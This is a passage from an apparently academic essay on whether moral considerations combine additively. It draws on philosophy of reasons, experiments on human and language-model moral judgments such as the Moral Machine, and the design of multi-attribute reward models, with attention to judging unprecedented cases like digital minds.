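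The second option keeps atomism only if a factor's "contribution" means the number that goes into the rule. If it means the difference the factor makes to the total, atomism fails, because replacing letting die with killing changes the total by −50 in one row and by 0 in the other.

As with the rival accounts of punishment, both options fit the same verdicts but suggest that people need to learn different things. If we reject atomism, people need to learn when the contribution of killing changes. If we use multiplication instead, they can apply the multiplier of zero to acts they have not considered, such as breaking the attacker's leg or lying to him. But a multiplier of zero would also excuse killing a man who was only about to slap her, so the multiplier has to depend on how serious the threat is.

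Contrast arguments can go wrong even if values add. For example, one might use a contrast argument against Kant's view of virtue and happiness, on the grounds that happiness must make the same difference whether Sue is virtuous or vicious. Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, replies that "Sue is virtuous" and "Sue is happy" overlap, because each includes the weaker statement "Sue is virtuous or happy". Adding their values counts the shared part twice. By the same rule, "Sue is happy and Sue is happy" would be worth twice as much as "Sue is happy", which is possible only if both are worth nothing. Brown suggests calling this mistake the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

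### Choosing factors that stay constant

Another defence of addition is that the counterexamples use the wrong factors. In an example from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat more bearable. However, heat and rain count against running only because they make it miserable, and the misery of the whole run already takes both into account. These defenders of addition apply it only to basic reasons, such as misery, not to reasons derived from them.

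Some philosophers treat additivity as a general requirement. Schwarz, for example, regards it as "a regulative structural constraint" on thinking about value. On this view, if the things a person claims to value do not combine additively, the person should revise the list. *Atomism About Value* (2004) defends the stronger thesis that all moral value ultimately comes from simple features that contribute the same value in every context.

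In the case of the woman at the pit, the constant factor might be violating someone's right to life. Pushing an innocent man violates that right, but an attacker may have forfeited it. Addition now gives the correct results, but people can use it only if they know which killings violate the right. The interaction now arises in identifying the factors rather than in weighing them. People have long-standing views about self-defence, war and consent among humans, but these views don't settle whether deleting a digital mind that has a recent backup violates its right to life.

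### A scale on which context sets the weights

In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) rejects atomism but maintains that the weights of moral considerations add up. He is responding to Jonathan Dancy's objection that the weight of a consideration, unlike that of butter on a kitchen scale, can depend on what else is being weighed. Tucker replies that even physical weight depends on context, since objects weigh less in space than on Earth. But once the relevant circumstances are fixed, each object's weight is stable, and the weights on the pan add up.

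On Tucker's model, each consideration has a default weight, its weight apart from any context. A disabler can remove this weight, as coercion may do to a promise, and an enabler can give weight to a consideration that has none by default. Amplifiers raise a consideration's weight and attenuators lower it. The result is its embedded weight. Tucker adds up the embedded weights, counting only basic reasons and subtracting any overlap. "It would cause pain" and "it would cause severe pain" should not both be counted in full, just as one would not add the weight of a phone to the weight of its processor.

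Tucker's main evidence comes from partiality. Suppose a man can save either his wife or two strangers, and is morally permitted to save his wife. Tucker thinks the marriage strengthens the reason her life already provides. Another explanation is that the marriage is a separate reason, added to the first. Tucker finds this comically awkward, because the man would then be thinking that he should save the strangers if he stood to lose only his wife, but that he would lose his marriage too.

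The model can also accommodate cases where weights don't seem to add up. Suppose that benefiting Bert alone or Ernie alone has a weight of 10, but benefiting both has a weight of 18. Tucker proposes that each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9, which gives a total of 18. Dalia Drai had objected that with this much freedom, a defender of the scale can always find weights that fit. Tucker answers that such adjustments must be systematic. If partiality amplifies a reason in one case, it must do so in many others.

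Weights may vary systematically, but that doesn't determine what they are in new cases. If helping one person has a weight of 10, one rule might reduce everybody's weight by 1 for each additional person who benefits. Another might make each additional person add 80% as much as the one before. Both rules give a total of 10 for one person and 18 for two, and they nearly agree about three, at 24 and 24.4. For ten people, the first gives 10 and the second about 44.6. People can reject the first rule because they already have views about helping ten people, but they have no such check on a rule for helping a billion copies of one mind.

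### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that we should reject the view that considerations add up, though he acknowledges its appeal. He quotes Errol Lord and Barry Maguire, who call additivity "intuitive, workable, and theoretically straightforward". He adds that it explains why competing considerations seem to pull in different directions when people deliberate, and that it justifies the contrast strategy.

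In the model he attacks, each factor has a weight that counts for an act if the factor is present and equally against it if the factor is absent. A person ought to act if the total is high enough, with zero as the threshold. Keeling tests the model on two kinds of case. A buyer who wants a plant that needs little water and flowers in summer ought to get one only if it has both features. A shopper who still needs baked beans and a purple scarf ought to enter a shop if it sells either.

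When only one of the two factors is present, the total is *w₁* − *w₂* or *w₂* − *w₁*, depending on which one it is. For the shop, both totals must favour acting, and for the plant, neither may. But one total is always the negative of the other, so they can lead to the same verdict only if the weights are equal and both totals are zero. If a tie counts in favour of acting, the model then gets the shop right and the plant wrong, and if a tie counts against acting, the reverse.

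Keeling considers several repairs. The tie rule could vary from case to case, but then something other than the weights has to determine which rule applies. The factors cannot determine it, since a court might ask a witness about the same two defendants either whether she saw both enter a bank or whether she saw at least one. Replacing exact weights with ranges reproduces the dilemma. If absent factors count for nothing instead of counting against the act, the model can handle the shop but still not the plant, because two weights that each fail to push the total above zero cannot do so together. The model could also include a constant "bias" for or against acting, but Keeling objects that nothing in ordinary deliberation corresponds to it.

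In these examples, each option has a drawback, since the plant costs money and visiting the shop takes time. Suppose each attractive feature counts 10 if present and 0 if absent, the price of the plant counts −15, and the visit counts −5. A plant with one feature then scores −5 and a plant with both scores 5, while the shop scores 5 with one item and 15 with both. Keeling stipulates that all other considerations balance out. But if the plant is free and no trouble to keep, it is less obvious that one good feature isn't enough. The dilemma also concerns the step from a total to a verdict about what to do, so someone could accept it and still believe that the values of outcomes add.

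### Factors that change sign

Dancy's particularism is a more radical challenge. Moral particularists deny that morality depends on general principles, and many of them base this on a view about how reasons work. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) divides that view into two theses. The first, holism, is that any consideration that favours an act in one context may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act that produces it, but the pleasure someone gets from torturing a cat seems to count against the torture. Having borrowed a book is a reason to return it to the lender, unless the lender stole it. The second thesis is that no finite formula describes how the reasons in a situation combine.

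Berker compares the particularist view of reasons to a version of Newtonian physics in which the pull between two bodies may vanish or reverse when a third body moves, and no formula gives the total force. He argues that if the force of a reason can change in this way and no formula combines reasons, it is no longer clear what particularists mean by calling something a reason.

Particularism implies no definite prediction about an unprecedented option. Holism holds only that a consideration's force and direction can change between cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, this allows some considerations to have the same force and direction in every actual case. Friendship might therefore be good in every society of digital minds that anyone ever builds, but under holism people cannot justifiably infer this from its having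 been good so far.

Dancy thinks people can be predictable without principles. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his 2004 book, *Ethics without Principles*, contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts moral principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Patty's friends can plausibly predict whether she will return a book, because they have seen her make similar decisions. But if the question is whether two minds should merge, they can't work out her verdict from her earlier ones, even if she would judge the merger correctly.

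*Particularism and Moral Theory*, by Cullity and Holton, discusses "weak particularism", on which some considerations vary in whether they count for or against an act and others do not. Dancy has conceded that there may be a "privileged few" that do not vary, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. That would help anyone judging a digital society, but it fixes only the direction of one consideration, and the word "undeserved" already includes a condition about context.

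### A limited stock of context rules

Tucker accepts holism but argues that talk of weight makes sense only if a limited number of circumstances can change it. This limit would restore much of the predictability that particularism removes. Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no features, and the weight of each depends on two others. Each feature then has four possible weights, one for each combination of those two, or 80 in total. If each weight could depend on all nineteen other features, the total would be 10,485,760. People who knew the 80 weights, and which features affect which, could judge any new combination of the twenty.

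It is uncertain whether the stock is that small. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motivation for particularism is that principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too. Richard Holton has described a position on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If that position is right, the rules people have drawn from past cases could all be correct and still not cover the next one. Two situations alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, but this guarantees a verdict only when a past case repeats exactly.

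Even a small stock can omit a rule that nobody could have learned from past cases. Every killing of a human so far has destroyed the only version of the victim. Being the only version might be an enabler, without which the usual reason against killing has no weight, or it might make no difference. All the judgments people have made about killing humans are consistent with both possibilities, but the two have opposite implications for deleting one of two identical minds.

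## Experiments on how people and language models judge combined cases

Thought experiments like the one about the woman at the pit can show that moral considerations interact, but not how often this happens or what rule people follow when it does. To find out, psychologists ask people to judge the same things separately and together. For example, they might ask people to rate each of two deeds and then rate someone who has done both, and check whether the last rating follows from the first two.

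### One person, several deeds

Early studies tested whether people add or average morally relevant facts. In 1976, for example, Lane and Anderson studied how people combine the intention behind an act with its outcome. If each person being judged has exactly two deeds, adding and averaging with fixed weights both predict that a given deed makes the same difference to the judgment whatever it is paired with.

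Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, found that this prediction fails. He asked people to rate the morality of pairs of objectionable behaviours, and their ratings depended on how far apart the two behaviours were as well as on their average. For example, a pair of behaviours scored −3 and −3 has the same average as a pair scored −1 and −5. If people subtract a quarter of the gap from the average, the first pair gets −3 and the second gets −4, which is the same as giving the worse behaviour three quarters of the weight. A model with a term for the gap explained more than half of the variance that additive models had left unexplained.

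Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) asked people to judge combinations of good and bad deeds. The worst deed dominated the judgment, and good deeds made up for it only partly. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) summarize the early findings by saying that people rate someone who has done one very bad thing as immoral even if that person has also done several very good things. They describe a similar pattern for likeableness. Someone with one favourable and one unfavourable trait seems only slightly more likeable than someone with two unfavourable ones, so a good trait adds much less when the other trait is bad.

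As with the gambles discussed earlier, each item's weight seems to depend on its rank, so an observer could learn the weights and apply them to new pairs of deeds.

### Character, deed and consequence

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, varied three features of a story in which a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The versions differ in whether the man has been loyal to his wife or cheating on her, whether he tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies, and whether he turns out to be healthy or to have syphilis, in which case his wife shows the first symptoms. Each of 525 people read all eight versions and rated how acceptable the man's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

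On average, telling the truth raised the rating by 4.4 points, loyalty by 1.9 and the good outcome by 0.5. But the effects did not simply add. These are the ratings that the researchers' fitted model gives when the outcome is bad:

| | He lies | He tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| He has been cheating | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| He has been loyal | 3.1 | 8.3 |

Addition would predict 3.1 + 6.0 − 2.0 = 7.1 for the loyal man who tells the truth, which is 1.2 points too low. The other two pairs of features also interacted, but only by about a third of a point.

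Pretest interviews suggest a reason. Several people said that a loyal man who lies about syphilis may have been loyal only because he never had the chance to cheat. The lie changed what they inferred about him from his loyalty. Perhaps good character has a constant value and people doubted that this man had it. If so, the values of character and honesty might still add. The values in the asthma study might also add if respondents imagined pain that wasn't mentioned.

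In a second experiment, 786 people each saw only one version of a story, so they could not have been reacting to the contrast between versions. Dubljević and colleagues added a story about a hijacked aeroplane and found that the three features varied in strength when the stakes were high. An observer who had learned the features' weights from the syphilis story could not have assumed that they applied to the hijacking.

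### Trading civilians for soldiers

Some psychologists have argued that people cannot weigh a prohibition on harming innocents against the number of lives saved, and so must choose one or the other. Most dilemmas can't test this claim because they offer only two options. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) devised a dilemma that allows compromise in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, but can end it sooner by bombing civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die if country A bombs nobody, no soldiers die if it kills 4 million civilians, and several options fall in between. The researchers gave 1,745 people 21 scenarios with different numbers, and 71% of the participants chose a compromise at least once.

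Most people's answers were also consistent. In each version of the story, between 71% and 78% of people made choices that all fitted a single ranking of outcomes. Almost none of the simulated respondents who answered at random, or who copied the average response to the numbers, were this consistent.

The average responses fitted a formula that is close to

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved and *α* is the weight on civilians. For a fixed *α*, this rule is additive. People compromise because square roots flatten out, so the first million lives saved in either group count for more than the fourth. A willingness to compromise is therefore no evidence of an interaction between the two groups.

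The interaction is between lives and consent. When the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war, *α* was 0.61, so in the scenario with 6 million soldiers the formula implies saving about 49% of them. *α* fell to 0.49 (saving about 61%) if the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 (saving about 27%) if the soldiers had volunteered. This fits Tucker's view that context sets the weights, which then add.

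The direction of these changes is easy to predict from ordinary ideas about consent, but their size is not. Someone who had seen only the answers about conscripts could not have worked out the 0.80. It is even less clear what weight people would give to the life of a digital soldier whose designers made it want to volunteer.

### The Moral Machine

The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars in which people in more than 200 countries and territories made roughly 40 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyses 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups contain up to twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a male executive, a criminal or a dog. The car may have to swerve to save a group, and the pedestrians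 may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

Their starting model was additive. Each kind of character has a fixed utility, and the value of a group is the sum of its members' utilities, with a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. The probability of saving the group on the left is

P(left) = e^V(left) / (e^V(left) + e^V(right))

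so the more valuable group usually survives, but not always. The researchers compared this model with a neural network that received the same information and could combine it in any way.

The additive model predicted better with small samples. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier analysis of about 12.5 million decisions, found that the network predicted better only with more than about 100,000 decisions. In the larger analysis, the additive model correctly predicted 75.6% of decisions about dilemmas it had not seen, and the network 76.8%. Neither could do much better because people disagree, so even somebody who knew the majority's choice in every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time.

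A gap of 1.2 percentage points sounds trivial, but the additive model was badly wrong about some kinds of dilemma. These examples are from the earlier analysis:

| Who could be saved | People who saved the first | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Man crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 69% | 31% | 73% |
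| Girl crossing illegally, or old woman crossing legally | 66% | 36% | 68% |
| Boy, or man, with no signal | 89% | 58% | 90% |

In the first three rows, the additive model predicts the wrong majority. In the first two, the car has to swerve to save a human who is crossing illegally. Across the whole dataset, people disliked both swerving and illegal crossing, and the two penalties together outweighed the difference in utility between a human and a cat. But when the choice was between a human and a pet, most people still saved the human.

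Agrawal and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the additive model with the network rather than with the raw decisions, because the additive model's largest mismatches with the raw decisions were often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network, trained on all of these dilemmas, treated the odd result as noise.

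The researchers then added features to the additive model in four rounds. The first round added features for the kind of contrast in a dilemma, such as humans against animals or young against old. The second added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people. The last two added combinations of these contrasts with swerving and illegal crossing. The final model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%, and people could still see what each feature contributed.

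This success supports decomposition, but some of the new features, such as "humans against animals", describe a choice rather than a single outcome, unlike friendship or suffering. A man's survival gets the bonus if the alternative is a cat's survival and loses it if the alternative is a boy's. If people really judge this way, their choices do not reveal a fixed value for each outcome, and a list of each outcome's own features would not be enough to predict what they choose.

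### Three exceptions confirmed by experiment

The later rounds also suggested three more specific effects, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in preregistered experiments. They recruited 2,086 people.

The first effect is that people seemed to drop their special preference for humans over animals when the human was a criminal. This was in addition to the low utility that the additive model already gave criminals. In the experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved the criminal at rates 11% to 28% lower than the other humans, and the difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.

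The second effect directly tests addition. If a car must hit either a girl or an old woman, adding the same kind of woman to each side should not change the choice under an additive rule, because the two added women cancel out. The choice usually stayed the same, unless the girl's side was crossing illegally. People largely excused a child who crossed illegally alone, but were harsher when an adult was crossing with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people think a child may not know better, whereas an adult should. Three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons in which they predicted no difference showed none.

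The third effect appears when there is no crossing signal, so nobody can tell whether the pedestrians are breaking the law. In choices between women and men, or between athletes and large people, participants tended to favour the women and the athletes. If the car was heading towards a woman or an athlete, participants treated that person as about halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but they treated a man or a large person in the same position almost like an illegal crosser. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

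Asking people about each feature separately would not have revealed these exceptions. It would have shown that people value girls highly, value adults somewhat less and disapprove of illegal crossing, but not that a girl's illegal crossing counts for more when an adult is present. The researchers found the exceptions because millions of people had already judged the combinations. They could then use the exceptions to predict judgments of dilemmas they had not used to fit the model.

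### People described by two acts

Language models make it easy to collect judgments of combinations. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the early experiments on a larger scale with ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In its benchmark, Moral Composition Arena, a model repeatedly chooses which of two people is morally better. In the first stage, each person is described by one of 229 acts. In the second, each is described by one of 160 pairs of acts. The ten models made 29,134 choices in total.

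The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and change after each match according to the result and the opponent's rating. They then compared the rating of each two-act profile with the sum of the ratings of its acts. On average across the models, the sum explained 73% of the variance in the profiles' ratings.

Some profiles combined an extreme virtue, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car, with a minor wrong, such as having drinks with a colleague during working hours without the boss knowing. Others combined two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. The summed ratings of the two groups averaged 2,119 and 2,120, so a judge who simply added the ratings would have scored the groups about equally. But every model rated the group with the extreme virtue higher, by an average of 35 points.

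The effect is modest, since a 35-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons, but it persisted in several checks. It was 40 points when the researchers compared only profiles whose sums were within 20 points of each other. Some labels are debatable, since the "minor" virtues included volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic, but the effect was 37 points when the researchers regrouped the profiles by human annotators' labels. But all 160 profiles were built from the same 20 acts, and the reported margins of error do not account for how much the result might change with other acts.

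The models' preference for an extreme virtue and people's tendency to let the worst deed dominate could both come from giving extra weight to the more extreme act, since the wrongs in these profiles were minor. The models also rated two minor wrongs above an extreme wrong with a minor virtue, although the sums in that comparison were less closely matched.

Twenty-five people judged ten of the same comparisons. In five, one profile had a much higher sum, and people agreed with the models in 91.2% of their choices. In the other five, one profile combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. People agreed with the models in only 62.4% of these choices, and the margin of error included an even split. All ten models favoured the same profile in each of these comparisons.

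When one model rated a profile higher than the sum predicted, the other models also tended to, with an average correlation of 0.565. Agreement among several models about a new combination is weak evidence that people would agree, because the models may all combine acts in a way that people disagree about.

### Why a good additive fit proves little

An additive rule can explain most of the variance in judgments even when the judge does not add. Suppose each of two deeds has a score from 1 to 5, and a judge gives the person the lower score, ignoring the better deed completely. If all 25 combinations are equally common, the sum of the two scores still explains 74% of the variance in the verdicts, slightly more than it explained in the language models' verdicts.

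The fit is good because the sum and the lower score usually rise and fall together. The line and the judge clearly differ when two people's scores have the same sum. Scores of 3 and 3 and scores of 5 and 1 both add up to 6, so the best-fitting line gives both people 2.2, but the judge gives the first person 3 and the second 1. This is why Zhang and colleagues matched profiles by their sums.

Some of the unexplained 27% of the variance is noise, because each profile appeared in only 15 comparisons per model, so it does not prove that the models depart from addition either. In the syphilis study, including interactions raised the explained share of the variance between versions only from 53.3% to 54.3%, even though one interaction was worth more than a point on a ten-point scale.

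Measures of overall fit average over cases, so they give common combinations more weight than rare ones. The additive model of the Moral Machine decisions fit well on average but mispredicted most people's choices between a jaywalker and a cat. For an unprecedented option, the average error over familiar cases matters less than the error for that particular combination, which no existing judgments can measure.

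### Dilemmas inside a language model

Researchers can also look for decomposition in a model's internal representations. A language model represents a text as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used moral texts and matched neutral ones to find a direction in this space for each of six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and authority. He then found a direction for each of the 15 kinds of dilemma that set two of these concerns against each other. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony.

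If dilemmas were represented purely as combinations of their two concerns, the direction for care against authority would lie in the plane containing the care and authority directions. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma direction's variance lay in the plane of its own two concerns, and about 88% lay outside it. The 12% was still 2.7 times the figure for planes made from two unrelated concerns, which was 4.4%. For a random direction, it would be about 0.1%. A larger model gave similar results, with 9.0% for a dilemma's own concerns and 3.2% for unrelated ones.

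Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remainder as a representation of the conflict itself. The remainder may also partly reflect writing style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the texts about single concerns were plain statements. He found that this difference explained why the two sets of directions initially formed separate clusters. The models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and gave no verdicts on the dilemmas. A model could represent a dilemma as more than its two concerns and still judge it by adding them up, or the reverse.

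### New combinations of familiar parts

All of these experiments recombine things that people already understand, such as adultery, lying, conscription, jaywalking and rescuing a baby from a burning car. Agrawal and colleagues tested their models on held-out dilemmas, but even these contained only characters and circumstances that also appeared in the dilemmas used for fitting. The experiments therefore test the rule of combination (premise 3) under favourable conditions, where it does fairly well if it includes exceptions and people have judged enough combinations to reveal them.

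Adding a twenty-first character to the Moral Machine would be a different kind of test. Suppose the car could hit either a dog or a robot containing a digital mind that was backed up this morning. The additive model has no utility for the robot, and we can't get one from the fifteen million decisions about the other characters. We also can't tell from those decisions whether the preference for humans over animals would apply to the robot. That preference was weaker for criminals, who are human, so it may not depend on species alone.

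## Reward models that score attributes separately

A reward model can score any text, whereas the additive model of the Moral Machine decisions could not score a robot. Developers train the reward model on human judgments, then train an AI system to produce outputs that it scores highly. It will score even a proposal for a society of merging minds, but no one can tell from the score alone whether the human judgments cover such a case. Most reward models score the text directly. Others first score attributes such as honesty and helpfulness and then combine those scores, much as the argument for decomposition recommends.

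### From pairwise choices to attribute scores

To build an ordinary reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score *r*, and assume that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible.

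Those choices show which response won, but not why or by how much. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their alternative, ArmoRM, starts from ratings of separate attributes. A language model with 8 billion parameters represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, and a linear layer converts that list into 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is a weighted sum:

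R = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉

The researchers fitted the attribute scores to ratings from eight datasets, then held them fixed while they trained the gate on pairwise choices.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley–Terry model from which ArmoRM took its language model scored 83.6, and a reward model about forty times as large scored 89.3. ArmoRM and the Bradley–Terry model were also trained on different data, so comparing them does not show how much of the gain came from separating the attributes. The benchmark's prompts are of familiar kinds, covering chat, safety and reasoning.

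### A weighted sum and a geometric mean

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for honesty. One response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for honesty, and another scores 0.5 for both. A weighted sum prefers the first:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, against 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

A weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, prefers the second:

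0.9^0.6 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.37, against 0.5^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 = 0.50

The weighted sum relies on the independence conditions that decision theorists study, so a gain in helpfulness raises the score by the same amount however dishonest the response is. Under the geometric mean, the same gain raises the score less when honesty is low, and not at all when honesty is zero.

Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean into a weighted sum too, so the two rules differ in the scale they use for each attribute. The plain sum treats a rise in honesty from 0.1 to 0.5 as equal to a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. On the logarithmic scale, the first rise is almost three times as large. Raters who give scores out of 5 or 10 seldom say which scale they mean.

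Changing the weights would correct this result. With 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for honesty, the lopsided response scores 0.42 and loses. But some balanced responses can't win under any weights. Suppose three responses score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45). Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided responses gets at least 0.5, while the balanced one always gets 0.45. A geometric mean with equal weights would rank the balanced response first, with 0.45 against 0.30 for each of the others.

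### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues introduced the gate because they considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and much less when a student wants help with algebra. In the example above, a gate might give honesty a weight of 0.4 for a request for a bedtime story and 0.7 for a question about medication. The dishonest response would score higher than the other response in the first case and lower in the second, with 0.34 against 0.50.

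The gate therefore brings interactions back, since the value of honesty now depends on the situation. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, warns that summarising ArmoRM with one fixed set of preferences would be misleading, because the effective weights change from prompt to prompt. In this respect the gate resembles Tucker's balance scale.

The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so it does not let a response's attributes interact. For a given question about medication, every answer is scored with the same weights. The gate therefore cannot make helpfulness count for less in a dishonest answer than in an honest one.

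The gate must also learn its interactions from prompts in its training data. It will produce weights for a question about whether two minds should merge, but no one has checked what those weights should be. If the gate behaves like the kernel models described earlier, it will build them from components and combinations that appeared in its training data.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a similar network to infer weights from prompts. For each prompt in a dataset of human choices, they score the response people preferred on every attribute and convert the scores into target weights, giving the most weight to the highest-scoring attributes. They reason that people prefer a response because it balances the attributes well for that prompt.

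This method can give weight to an attribute that made no difference. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.3 for humour, and the rejected one scores 0.9 and 0.1. The responses differ only in humour, but the formula, at its simplest setting, gives harmlessness a weight of 0.65 and humour 0.35.

Other designs let the user set the weights. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single language model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method concentrates training on the weightings on which the model currently performs worst. On most of their tasks, it produced the best range of trade-offs among the methods compared and used less than half the training compute of the most efficient alternative. However, the reward is still a weighted sum, and the experiments used at most three attributes.

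### Length and quality

Scoring attributes separately doesn't guarantee that each score adds different information. In ArmoRM's data, most attributes were highly correlated with verbosity, so responses with high scores for helpfulness or correctness also tended to be long. Because the gate's weights can't be negative, any weighted sum of those scores would favour long answers.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate length from quality by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score:

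adjusted score = original score − λ × verbosity

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that the attribute's adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity in one reference dataset. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A response that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity gets an adjusted score of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. A terser response that scores 0.7 and 0.2 gets 0.6, so it ranks higher.

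That reversal is right if the longer response is padded, but wrong if the user asked for a complete proof. The correlation alone doesn't show whether raters are impressed by length or the questions need long answers. A zero correlation across a whole dataset could also result from a positive correlation for some kinds of prompt and a negative one for others. And a λ that works for the reference dataset may be too large or too small for prompts unlike those in it.

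### Attributes that a network finds for itself

Collecting ratings for 19 attributes is expensive, and someone has to choose the attributes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead extract features from the language model itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal list of numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Ideally, each entry stands for one thing people can recognise.

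The researchers trained the autoencoder on about 50 million passages of web text, using the language model's internal state at the end of each sentence. In the largest version, the longer list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. They then kept the first half of the language model, attached the frozen autoencoder, and trained the combined system on about 80,000 pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. To compute the reward, the system multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's learned weight and adds the results.

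Another model, GPT-4o, described the features only afterwards, from the texts that activated them. A feature it described as ethical considerations has a positive weight, and one that responds to advice about crimes such as hacking and credit card theft has a negative weight.

The system scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Its lead over GPT-4.1 comes largely from one category, "focus", where it scored 96.0 and GPT-4.1 scored 73.4. GPT-4.1 was much better on factuality, at 82.9 compared with 68.5. Replacing the autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the features themselves seem to help.

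Multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and left the other scores almost unchanged.

These results do not show that an option's value is the sum of the separate values of its attributes. Even an ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal numbers, because its last layer is linear. Attributes interact in the earlier layers, which turn text into features, and a single feature can stand for a combination such as dangerous advice in a friendly tone. A weighted sum of 65,536 learned features can therefore capture many interactions that a weighted sum of "dangerous" and "friendly" would miss.

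The tests used only familiar kinds of options. The researchers used the RM-Bench dataset to interpret the features and call it "out-of-distribution", but its examples include programming, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests. RewardBench 2 likewise tests skills such as factual accuracy and following instructions.

### Attributes from a written constitution

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) takes its attributes from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The researchers then repeatedly revised this rubric so that each item described one behaviour and a higher score always meant more of it. For example, they replaced an item on political balance with one for how fully a response develops left-leaning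 arguments and another for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments.

The researchers kept the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they planned to adjust. The language model they were about to train then scored several candidate responses to each prompt on those items. To score sycophancy, it compared each response with a new one written without the user's opinion in the prompt. The same model also ranked the candidates by applying the constitution, which people had written, and the researchers found the weights that best predicted these rankings from the scores.

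Next, they changed selected weights, chose the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and trained the model to imitate those choices. They repeated this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

The changes mostly had the intended effects. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones made all three models more conservative, including on seven groups of topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. More weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The political and helpfulness adjustments were largely independent, although extra weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal.

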